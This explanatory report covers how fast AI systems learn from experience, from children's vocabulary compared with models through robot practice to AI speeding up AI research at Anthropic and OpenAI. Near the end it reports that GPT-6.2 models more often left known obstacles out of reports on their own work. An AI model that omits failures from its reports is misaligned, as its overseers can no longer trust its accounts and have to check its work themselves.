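Children also learn words more slowly than the model with internet vision at first, but faster later. Assuming 4,000 waking hours a year, the whole collection amounts to about seven months of experience. A one-year-old has had more than that but, judging from parents' reports, still recognises few of the words in the test. Children speed up sharply in their second year, and their learning curve becomes much steeper than the model's. On a harder vocabulary test for children aged 5 to 12, the best model scored only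 48%, partly because many of the words never occurred in its training data. Frank and colleagues suggest that better memory, attention and social understanding may explain the children's acceleration, but they call this speculation.

The comparison is rough, because the model went through the same pairs 20 times in random order, while a child experiences each moment once. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* cites Bowers (2025), who argues that such differences undermine any conclusions about how children learn. It also cites Yang and Ren (2025), whose vision models performed competitively after a single pass through the video, with a small store of earlier frames to revisit. The repeated passes may therefore not matter much, at least for vision.

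### Predicting the hidden parts of a scene

A model can also learn from video without any words, by predicting what it has not been shown. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, LeCun objects that video contains too much unpredictable detail for the obvious method, which is to predict every pixel. For example, nobody can predict the position of each leaf on a tree moving in the wind, and a model that tries will produce a blurry average.

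His alternative is a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts an abstract description of the scene. The description can leave out each leaf's position and still record that a tree is there and moving. Meta's V-JEPA 2, from 2025, uses a network called the encoder to turn video into lists of numbers. The software hides some regions of the video, and a second network, the predictor, estimates their numbers from those of the visible regions. Training compares these estimates with the numbers the encoder produces from the whole video.

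V-JEPA 2 trained on more than a million hours of internet video, according to the survey *World Models* (2026). It correctly identified the movement in 77.3% of clips on Something-Something v2, a test of motion understanding. Predicting what a person in a kitchen would do next was harder, and the right action was among its five best guesses about 40% of the time. A million hours is about 62 times as long as the four-year-old in LeCun's example has been awake, so these results are no evidence that machines can learn from as little visual experience as children do.

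A model can't learn from internet video what happens when a particular robot receives a particular command. Meta therefore trained a version on less than 62 hours of robot video to predict the next state of the scene from the current state and the robot's action. It could plan movements for real robot arms without training on the specific task.

Its successor RoboJEPA, which Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, describe, plans in the same general way. A person supplies a picture of the finished task, and the encoder turns it into a list of numbers, z_goal. The system tries out many possible sequences of actions, *a*, in the predictor and looks for the one whose predicted result, ẑ(a), is closest to the goal:

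a* = argmin ‖ẑ(a) − z_goal‖₁

The double bars mean adding up the absolute differences between the two lists. Suppose the goal is (2, 5). If the predicted result of moving a cup to the left is (3, 5), the distance from the goal is 1. If the predicted result of lifting the cup is (2, 9), the distance is 4, so the system selects the move to the left. Real descriptions contain many thousands of numbers. The system repeats the search as the scene changes, which lets it correct earlier errors.

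RoboJEPA used 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot, some of them simulated. The video covered 6,692 hours of recorded actions, more than 100 times as much as V-JEPA 2 used. The largest version has eight billion parameters. On a real arm, larger versions succeeded more often at grasping, lifting, and picking up and placing objects. Versions with at least two billion parameters kept the gripper closed after grasping an object, while smaller ones often opened it by accident and dropped the object.

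Zholus and colleagues also found that the error in the model's predictions falls predictably with the computation used in training, *C*:

L(C) = A · C^(α − γ ln C) + E

Here E is the error that no amount of computation removes, and the team estimates A, α and γ from its results. Models with lower prediction error also planned better in simulation, so a developer can forecast roughly how much a larger model will help before training it. This forecasting worked only with the newer V-JEPA 2.1 as the encoder. With V-JEPA 2, larger predictors did not improve as reliably. As in the study of children's words, the quality of the machine vision limited what a model could learn from it.

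### Elementary questions about pictures

Commercial models can describe a photograph or read a chart, but their vision is less reliable than their reasoning. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models from leading developers on 544 elementary questions, some with pictures. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them (there are four). In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

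The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt. On average, they answered every variant correctly in every repeated run for 85.8% of the groups. If a model with 97% accuracy made its mistakes at random, it would answer all four variants correctly in all four runs for only 61% of the groups (0.97¹⁶). The mistakes therefore seem to cluster on certain questions, as one would expect from a persistent weakness.

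Errors in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers. Kelly and colleagues report that extra reasoning produced "far smaller gains" on these questions than on text and symbolic tasks, such as arithmetic and following rules. This is probably because a model reasons about what its vision has already extracted. A model that has mistaken a green letter for a yellow one can reason at length about the order of the colours and still give the wrong answer. In an arithmetic problem, all the numbers are in the text, so the model can check each step against them. The models also answered in a single turn without outside tools. A model that could enlarge part of the picture and look again might gain more from extra reasoning.

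The 73% is a share of mistakes, so it does not mean models get most visual questions wrong. If it also holds for the five best models, they make visual mistakes in only about two of every 100 answers. The designers began with mistakes people had shared on social media and kept only seed questions that at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 had failed at least once in four attempts. This makes the test good at finding weaknesses but a poor sample of everyday pictures. Some of the weaknesses are already shrinking, since Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress by leading models over the previous six months.

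Other tests from the same autumn also point to perception. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures by 24 models on visual tasks that people solve intuitively. It attributed 53% to visual perception, 41% to inferring what the picture implies, and only 5% to abstract reasoning. The most common mistake was missing a decisive visual clue. When five or more models failed the same task, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason. Models from different companies therefore share many weaknesses, perhaps because they learn from similar pictures in similar ways.

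*HumanSightBench* (2026) divides vision into 21 abilities and found much larger failures than Humanity's First Exam did. Eight models had three tries at each of its 2,876 questions, and all eight failed the same 16%. Among counting questions, that share was 61.8%. The researchers later added GPT-6 Astra, which came first outright in 11 abilities but trailed Qwen 3.8 Max on colour perception. The best score for recognising text in pictures was only 45.3%.

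Humanity's First Exam measures how well trained models see. The models answer each question without practice or correction, so the results don't show how many examples a model would need to learn to count mugs reliably. Poor vision could still slow learning, because a system that misreads the screen may draw the wrong lesson from its last action. In Frank and colleagues' study, the same method of learning words did far better with good vision, so some apparently slow learning may result from poor vision, though the good vision had itself taken 1.7 billion images to learn.

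## How much practice robots need in the physical world

Internet video doesn't record motor commands, so a robot has to learn them from its own movements or from recordings of someone steering it. In 2025 and 2026, robots that started from large pretrained models learned narrow jobs to a high standard, some with about 20 minutes of practice and others with probably tens or hundreds of hours. Their pretraining had used far more recorded movement than this practice did. One leading model succeeds on 60% to 80% of attempts at unfamiliar tasks, compared with over 90% on many of the tasks it was trained on.

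### Why robot data is expensive

Unlike a coding assistant, a robot can't run many attempts at once, and each attempt takes as long as the movement itself. Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026) point out in *RL Token* that every failure also takes effort and causes wear. After a robot folds a shirt, someone usually has to crumple it again before the next attempt. Someone may also have to judge the result, since a program can't check a folded shirt as easily as a line of code.

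Demonstrations take even more labour. Developers usually collect them by teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot by remote control while software records the camera images and the position of every motor. The Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg compares this to puppetry in his *Science Robotics* editorial *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025). The operator chooses every motion of a job such as folding a towel, then repeats the job over and over.

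Goldberg estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a leading vision-language model. The largest robot dataset reported by August 2025 held about one year of video paired with motor commands, collected in less than a year. If a general-purpose robot needs as much data as that model, and collection continues at about one year of data per year, collecting enough will take about 100,000 years.

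Both assumptions are doubtful. Nobody knows how much movement data a general-purpose robot needs, and an hour of reading may teach much more or much less than an hour of folding towels. Collection has also sped up. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reports 270,000 hours of recorded manipulation in November 2025, and the company's *GEN-1* reports more than half a million hours five months later. The increase is about 26 years of data. At that pace the gap would close in roughly 1,600 years, which is still not a useful forecast but shows how much the answer depends on the rate of collection. These recordings also come from devices worn by people, so they lack the robot motor commands that Goldberg's estimate counts.

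Goldberg expects general-purpose robots to arrive eventually. To get the data they need sooner, he wants companies to combine learning with conventional engineering, making robots reliable enough to sell so they can collect data while they work. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, gathered 22 years of robot data in four years by sorting more than 100 million packages. He has a commercial interest in this approach, and data from sorting packages may not help much with cooking or laundry.

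### What simulation can and can't replace

A simulator avoids most of these problems because it can run many virtual robots at once, reset them instantly and never wear them out. Goldberg says simulated data works well for robots that fly or walk, and even for backflips. Ai, Dai and colleagues trained a single control program on about 1,000 simulated robot bodies, including humanoids and machines with four or six legs. The program then controlled real robots without further training, even when the researchers had restricted how far some joints could move.

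Simulation is much less reliable for handling objects. The result of a grasp depends on exactly where the gripper touches the object, how both deform, and friction caused by microscopic differences in their surfaces. Simulators can't model these accurately because people can't measure them accurately. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. A robot may therefore learn a grip that holds only in the simulator, even though the simulated video looks realistic.

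Cloth adds to the difficulty because it can bend almost anywhere. A small error in the first fold changes the shape the robot has to grasp for the second, so errors build up. A walking robot also depends on contact and friction, but it can often correct a slightly wrong step with the next one.

Internet video can't easily replace physical practice. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but software can't yet recover precise three-dimensional finger movements from two-dimensional images. Developers therefore still need data from the physical world for jobs such as folding laundry.

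### From demonstrations to practice

Physical Intelligence, an American start-up, teaches a robot a job by demonstrating it, correcting the robot's mistakes and letting it practise. The company's paper *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model of the same name learned to fold laundry, make espresso and assemble cardboard boxes.

The robot is controlled by a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. It starts from Google's Gemma 3, a model with four billion weights that had already been trained on pictures and text. A smaller network added to it generates the movements. The team then pretrained the model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, covering many tasks and many kinds of robot, and finally trained it on demonstrations of the specific job.

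A robot that learns by imitation can at best perform as well as the people it copies. A small slip can also put it in a position that no demonstration covered, where it is likely to slip again. Practice can fix both problems, but only if the robot can tell which of its movements helped.

A person labels each attempt as a success or a failure. This says little about any one movement in an attempt that lasts several minutes, so the team also trained a second network to estimate how many time steps remain until the job is done. Failed attempts count as extremely long. The software uses these estimates to calculate the advantage of each movement:

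advantage = steps left before − steps left after − steps used

The robot takes 50 steps per second. Suppose it is folding a shirt and the network estimates that 3,000 steps remain. One second later the estimate is 2,900. The robot used 50 steps to get 100 steps closer to finishing, so the advantage is +50. If it drops a sleeve instead and the estimate rises to 3,400, the advantage is 3,000 − 3,400 − 50, or −450.

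The software labels roughly the best 40% of movements "Advantage: positive" and the rest "Advantage: negative". It always labels human corrections positive. The model trains on all of the movements, including its mistakes, and learns which ones go with which label. When the robot works, the software gives the model the positive label so that it produces the better kind of movement.

Amin and colleagues count practice in attempts. The hours in the next table are a rough estimate, based on every attempt lasting as long as the time limit for a success, and they exclude time spent on resets. Several robots did the practice.

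| Job | Attempts, including those with corrections | Estimated robot time | Change in successes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 600 | 33 hours | Up 50% |
| Espresso | 843 | 47 hours | More than doubled |
| Varied laundry | 737 | 102 hours | More than doubled |
| Boxes | 1,920 | 320 hours | Doubled |

The true times could be quite different, because the paper also describes the jobs as taking 5 to 15 minutes, which is longer than some of the limits. The box figure is especially uncertain, because 600 of the 960 attempts in each round are the robot's own according to the main text but demonstrations according to the appendix.

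Practice also cut failures on espresso and varied laundry by about half. Success rates reached 90% or more on every job except varied laundry. However, the number of boxes completed per hour fell after the first round of practice and doubled only after the second.

In a stricter test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position that often led it to fold the shirt wrongly. It succeeded 97% of the time after two rounds of 600 attempts. According to the paper, this required no human corrections, though the appendix lists 658 correction episodes among the data collected for the test.

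The company also had the robot make espresso for 13 hours and fold laundry in an unfamiliar home for over two hours. The company ran both these demonstrations and the tests that produced the measured results. Amin (2026), the version published at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference, reports the same main gains.

The robot needed people to label its attempts, correct it and reset the scene. Each round of training also restarted from the pretrained weights, using all the data collected for the job so far, because this kept the model from drifting over repeated rounds.

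### Twenty minutes of practice

A method from Stanford needs much less robot time on shorter tasks. In *EXPO-FT*, Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026) started with an earlier Physical Intelligence model, π0.5, and had a robot practise eight tasks, including flipping an egg, hitting a pool ball into a pocket and putting a flower into a wine bottle. After an average of 19.1 minutes of practice, the robot succeeded in all 30 test trials of each task.

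The pretrained model generates several short sequences of movements. A small network makes a small adjustment to each, and a second network estimates how likely each original and adjusted sequence is to succeed. The robot carries out the one with the highest estimate. Because the adjustments are small, the robot only tries movements close to ones that were already plausible. It also learns while it practises, whereas π∗0.6 collected a batch of attempts before each retraining.

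The 19 minutes exclude much of the work. If the pretrained model did badly at a task, the team first collected demonstrations and trained it until it succeeded about 40% of the time. During practice, a person could take over with a hand controller, and did so often at first. The team also wrote a program for each task to recognise success. In the sweet-scooping task, the program used colours in the camera image to check that the scoop held sweets, then checked that they had reached the right container. Someone would have to repeat much of this for a new task.

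Thirty successes in a row are also limited evidence of reliability, because a robot with a true success rate of 90% would still achieve them 4% of the time. The combined record across all eight tasks, 240 successes in 240 trials, is much stronger evidence, although three of the tasks are stages of one job, hanging and plugging in a string of lights.

More precise work can take longer. Xu and colleagues, also at Physical Intelligence, kept the large model frozen and trained only small networks that refined the robot's movements. Within minutes to a few hours of practice, the robot got faster and more reliable at fastening zip ties, plugging in chargers and Ethernet cables, and installing screws. On one difficult screw task, success rose from 20% to 65%. On some tasks, the robot became faster than people controlling it remotely.

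Some adaptation needs no practice by trial and error. *VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026) fine-tuned a general vision-language model on 30 demonstrations per task, which let a robot arm do tasks that were too hard for the model without the demonstrations. Fast-moving tasks are a separate problem because a large model may still be calculating when the robot has to react. *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) extends the Stanford method to such tasks and describes the problem as largely unexplored.

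### One hour on a robot, half a million hours on people

Generalist AI pretrained its models on data from people instead of robots, recorded by cheap devices that people wore during millions of everyday activities. According to Generalist, this produces faster and more fluent movements than teleoperation, in which operators can't feel what they touch and often can't see it well. Robots enter the training only when the model learns a specific job, so it has to learn the job and the robot's body together.

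The company reports these success rates, with about one hour of robot data behind each GEN-1 result:

| Job | GEN-0 without pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

The first two columns are the best evidence for the value of pretraining, because they compare the same kind of model with and without it. Average success was 19% without pretraining and 64% with it. The further rise to 99% has several possible causes, because GEN-1 also used more data, more computation, reinforcement learning and new methods for running the model.

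These are Generalist's own claims about three jobs that it chose and tested itself. The company says that some other jobs fell short of 99%, and that some would need even higher reliability or speed to be useful. The one hour also comes after pretraining on movement data equal in length to about 86 years of a person's waking life. The robot learns the new job quickly for much the same reason a language model can learn from a few examples in its context.

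With GEN-0, the company had also found that more pretraining data predictably reduced the model's error in predicting the next movement, even after further training on a particular kind of task. The company wrote in the announcement that "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". But a robot can predict most movements well and still drop the phone at the critical moment, so a result about prediction error doesn't establish how much data would bring any given new job to 99%.

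### New tasks, rooms and bodies

A robot that has practised one job thoroughly may do badly at another. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) tested how well a later Physical Intelligence model handled tasks, rooms and robots missing from its training data. Its success rates were often above 90% on familiar tasks, but ranged from 60% to 80% on unfamiliar tasks and on familiar tasks with a robot that had never done them.

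The hardest transfer to a different robot involved folding shirts. The training data for this task came from small, light two-armed robots, while the test used a pair of much larger and heavier industrial arms for which the company had collected no laundry data. The model folded the shirts successfully 80% of the time. Human operators of the smaller robots often tilted the gripper, but the model gripped the cloth from straight above, which suited the longer arms.

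Ai and colleagues also had ten teleoperators, who averaged 375 hours of practice with various robots, try the same job on the large arms for the first time. They succeeded 80.6% of the time and completed 90.9% of the task on average, compared with 85.6% for the model. The comparison covers only first attempts by already skilled operators and an already trained model, so it doesn't measure how quickly either would improve. The operators also had to control the arms remotely, which is much harder than folding a shirt by hand.

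The model could follow sequences of three to six instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms that it had never seen. It could also do some short new tasks immediately, such as wiping headphones or spinning a desk fan, but it needed help with longer ones. It could not cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, a job of up to five minutes, when given only that instruction, but a person could talk it through the job with instructions such as "open the air fryer". The team then used the coaching sessions to train a planner that gave the instructions itself. Over five tasks, the robot did about as well with the planner as with a human coach, and nobody had to demonstrate the movements by teleoperation.

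Variety in the training data mattered as well as quantity. The team trained one version of the model without the most varied fifth of its robot data and another without a random fifth. The version without the most varied data did much worse at new short tasks, although both had the same amount of data. A developer may therefore gain less from recording another thousand hours of the same job than from recording a thousand different jobs.

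Developers can also pass on what one robot has learned to others, which can make up for the long practice a job requires. π0.7 trained on recordings that included the earlier π∗0.6 robots' practice. Without further practice, it matched the separately trained specialists on their own jobs, and it completed more boxes and varied laundry per hour than they did. Hundreds of hours of practice on one job may be worthwhile if thousands of robots can then do it, whereas each human barista has to learn to make espresso individually.

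The success rates on new tasks depend on what counts as new. Ai and colleagues did not deliberately collect robot data for the air fryer task, but similar appliances appeared in videos of people and in datasets from other sources. They acknowledge that with so much varied data, they can't be certain which tasks the model has never seen. The shirt-folding result is clearer evidence that a skill can transfer to a new robot body, because the company knew it had collected no laundry data on the large arms.

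## How fast AI is speeding up AI research

AI research happens mostly on computers, so an AI system can take part without the slow physical practice a robot needs. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from about 1% in early spring. But the company's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety and performance document for a model released in September, reports no sustained doubling of progress due to AI. Both can be true because most published figures cover only parts of research, and making one part much faster can barely speed up the whole.

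### What eight times as much code is worth

Claude wrote a few percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared software before the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. By May 2026, Claude's share had risen to more than 80%, according to Anthropic. This figure is fairly conservative because it misses some of Claude's work and treats lines generated by other software as human-written.

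Output per engineer is a more relevant measure. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality.

Some of the extra code is also for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save Anthropic four years of work, because the company would not have assigned anyone to the job.

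Thomas Kwa (2026), who works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, estimated how much an eightfold increase in code raises research output. Assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old, he found that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output under every economic model he considered. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree, and that Claude checked his mathematics but no other person did.

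A very simple model, not Kwa's own, illustrates why the gain is so much smaller than eight. Suppose output depends equally on code and on everything else a researcher does, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results:

output = √(code × other work)

If code rises eightfold and the other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. If Claude uses two lines where a person would have used one, the useful code has only quadrupled and output doubles. With four lines, output rises by a factor of 1.4. The result therefore depends heavily on Kwa's assumption about code quality.

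Researchers' own estimates are higher. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticized an earlier staff survey that Anthropic had used to assess the danger from automated AI research. It judged that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of problems with its sample size, its framing and the granularity of its questions. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before automating it completely.

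### Research with and without a score

Anthropic runs the same test on every new model. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. It rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

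The figure of 52 measures the speed of the finished code, not the speed at which Claude does research. Anthropic warns against reading it as the speed-up of a real training run, because the result depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved. Comparing models with each other, and with a person on the same task, is more informative.

Each model started from the same code, so Mythos Preview did better because it was a newer, more capable model (perhaps with a better harness), not because Claude had spent a year practising the task. Anthropic's other tests also compare successive releases, so they too are evidence of fast progress on the third time scale described in the first section.

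Anthropic also gave a group of Claude agents a more open problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was 0% if the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor and 100% if it did as well as when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached roughly 23% in about a week, while the agents reached 97%. The agents worked in parallel for a total of 800 hours, about ten times as long as the two people if each worked a 40-hour week, and used about $18,000 of computation.

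The agents designed every experiment themselves, which the earlier speed test did not require. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' solution did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. A numerical score also lets agents quickly find out which ideas failed, but many research questions have no such score, so someone has to decide whether the result is convincing.

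Anthropic tested this kind of judgment more directly on 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn in real sessions, such as attempts to work out why a training run kept crashing. It gave models the work up to that point and asked what to do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better in 51% of cases and Mythos Preview's better in 64%.

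Anthropic picked these moments because the researcher had chosen poorly, which favours the models. In another 127 moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Claude may therefore be useful for a second opinion when a project goes off course, but the test is weak evidence that it could run the project alone.

### The share of research that Claude leads

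In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index's scale, which Epoch AI developed and which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

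By August, Claude had reached AL4 on 26% of the work and AL3 or higher on more than 90%. The AL4 share rose very quickly, although its starting point is slightly uncertain. Mint gives less than 1% in February, while The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives 1% in March. Claude did not reach full autonomy in any part of the work that Anthropic measured, as Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* also reports.

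Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records and used its own models to make the ratings. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method for this and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky. If the models overstate Claude's share, the 26% is too high, although the rise could still be real. Work people do in conversation or in their heads leaves fewer records, so the index may also miss some of the human contribution.

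### OpenAI's "research intern"

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to release a model. The company's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

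OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Agents across the research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday, while before June they had run for less total time than the staff worked. These figures measure effort, so eight hours an agent spends on a failed experiment count as much as eight hours on a successful one.

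Success is harder to measure. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, and left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. It reports that success rates generally rose between January and July. But among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed a human to intervene at least once. The definition of the intern includes tasks several times longer than these, and OpenAI says that agents need more steering as tasks get more complex.

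In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Ramez Naam read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat rather than rising. On Anthropic's nearest equivalent measure, Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks rose 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May. That figure is not comparable with OpenAI's, because Anthropic counted a session as successful only if Claude needed no corrections. Claude also judged which sessions were successful.

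OpenAI's agents did more of every kind of research activity in August than in January, but high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the text they produced. That fraction may understate their role in planning, since deciding which experiment to run takes far fewer words than writing the code for it. The small fraction is still consistent with OpenAI's account that people choose the direction and agents do the work.

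The company published new evidence on 17 November with GPT-6.2 Astra. In OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra becomes its first publicly released model to meet the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, one of the risks that the company tracks. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol did not meet it. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the card's descriptions of five tests:

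| Test | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Find out why real OpenAI experiments failed, from their code and logs |
| KernelGen 1P | Write a small program that does a calculation faster on an OpenAI chip |
| NanoGPT | Cut the time needed to train a small language model to a set accuracy |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve a trained model at a task, within a limit on time and computation |
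| MLE-Bench Revised | Build a model for a data competition |

All five set the goal in advance, as Anthropic's speed test does. According to thezvi, the NanoGPT score jumped hugely while some other scores fell, and the tests don't give a full picture without experience of using the model internally. Researchers also need to be able to trust what an agent tells them. Both new models were worse than GPT-6 Astra in this respect, because they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. If a model doesn't report that half its data failed to load, a researcher has to discover this by checking, which takes up some of the time the model saved.

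### Why a 52-fold speed-up may add only 11%

Anthropic explains the limit on such gains with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. Suppose a fraction *p* of a job becomes *s* times as fast and the rest stays the same. The whole job then speeds up by

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If a laboratory spends 10% of its time on work that becomes 52 times as fast, its total time falls to 0.9 + 0.1/52, or about 0.902, of what it was, an overall speedup of about 1.11 times. Even if that work took no time at all, the overall speedup would still be only about 1.11 times, because the other 90% would take as long as before.

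| Share of the work that speeds up | Total gain if that part is 3 times as fast | Total gain if it is 52 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.07× | 1.11× |
| 50% | 1.50× | 1.96× |
| 90% | 2.50× | 8.52× |

All the progress from Opus 4 to Mythos Preview would add about four percentage points to the overall gain if it applied only to a part of the work that takes 10% of the time. The same progress matters far more if it applies to nearly everything a laboratory does.

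The share of work that Claude leads is not enough to calculate the overall speedup either, because it doesn't measure how much time people save. Suppose people need a tenth of their former time for the 26% that Claude leads, half for another 65% in which it collaborates, and all of it for the remaining 9%. The total time falls to 0.026 + 0.325 + 0.09, or 0.44 of the original, so the work goes 2.3 times as fast. If collaboration saves only a fifth of their time, the work goes 1.6 times as fast, even though the index value is the same.

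Amdahl's law can also understate how much AI helps. It assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but when experiments become easier to run, researchers run more of them and may learn things they would otherwise not have had time to find out. Anthropic argues that most AI progress comes from incremental experiments like these, and that major new ideas arrive years apart. If that is right, AI can speed up a laboratory's research considerably even if it never learns to choose good research problems.

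The slower parts then take up a growing share of the time. At Anthropic, human code review has become a bottleneck, and employees produce far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. Claude now checks proposed code changes alongside human reviewers. A test found that its review would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past failures of the claude.ai website, so it reduces the reviewers' work but doesn't replace them.

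Computation is another limit. The number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August, but the company's supply of computation had also grown, so the increase wasn't all due to agents. That month, after OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, the computation it gave to one kind of training for them fell by 59.2% in a week. About 85% of the freed computation went to other models. This suggests that researchers had plenty of experiments waiting for chips, and faster coding would have made little difference to those experiments.

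### The pace of progress as a whole

The best test of whether AI is speeding up AI research is whether better models arrive sooner. Anthropic points to METR's measurements of the longest tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, where a task's length is the time a person would need to do it. This length used to double every seven months and now doubles roughly every four.

Anthropic illustrates the trend with three of its models. Claude Opus 3 managed tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed tasks of an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks a year after that. Task length doubled about four and a half times in the first year and three times in the second. Progress between these models was therefore faster in the year when Claude wrote hardly any of Anthropic's code than in the year when it came to write a large part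 of it. Three models are too few to establish a slowdown, but they show that something other than AI-written code can produce very fast progress. More computation and new training methods are obvious candidates.

The Opus 5.5 system card reports that AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of progress, which is consistent with this. That finding does not rule out a smaller acceleration or contradict Kwa's estimate. If progress depends equally on researchers' output and on computation, by the same square-root rule as before, doubling researchers' output without adding computation makes progress 1.4 times as fast. Their output would have to quadruple for the pace of progress to double.

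Whether such gains compound also depends on how much harder each new generation is to build. Suppose a laboratory takes six months to develop a model that makes research 1.4 times as fast. If the next improvement of the same size needs 1.3 times as much research, it will take 6 × 1.3/1.4, or 5.6 months, and progress speeds up. If it needs 1.5 times as much, it will take 6.4 months, and progress slows down even though AI is helping more than before. In the experiments on self-modifying systems described earlier, improvements also became harder to find as the easy ones ran out, though on a much smaller scale.

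Evidence from November leaves the overall trend unclear. On OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, thezvi found too few results to tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra was on the existing trend or above it. On Epoch AI's own index, GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's models had previously trailed OpenAI's, and thezvi suggests that Anthropic's trend may have steepened recently partly because the company was catching up, with more resources and a change of focus. The steeper trend therefore doesn't necessarily mean that Claude has sped up the company's research.

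## Whether slow learning holds back self-improvement

AI systems with fixed weights already do part of the work of building their successors, so weak learning from experience doesn't rule out self-improvement in the broad sense. People disagree about how far and how fast it can go before AI learns as well as a human researcher does. The answer probably depends on the kind of research. An AI that needs a hundred times as much practice as a person can still learn a skill sooner if many copies can practise at once, but not if each attempt has to wait for the result of the last.

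### Why it might

By June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays. Patel (2025) rated them five out of ten at this work, but his main complaint was that they never got better. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things and thinking about what his audience liked. A model could do something similar within a session. It began to make good suggestions about four paragraphs into an essay, once it had seen his own rewrite, but it lost what it had learned when the session ended.

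Patel compares the situation to teaching the saxophone to a series of students. When one makes a mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes instructions for the next, who has to play from the instructions alone. No child would learn the instrument this way, however good the instructions became. The comparison works best for skills that are hard to put into words, and doesn't fit the invoice threshold in the first section, which one sentence can convey completely.

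In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel writes that developers deal with slow learning by paying companies to build practice environments, in which a model learns, for example, to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. He argues that this is pointless if models will soon learn on the job. If they won't, he thinks human-level AI isn't close, because people don't have to rehearse every program they might use.

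Patel gives the example of a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her that developers could easily train a model to do this. But the training would cover only one laboratory's way of preparing slides, and the next small task would need its own training. He thinks human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a training programme for each part of their job.

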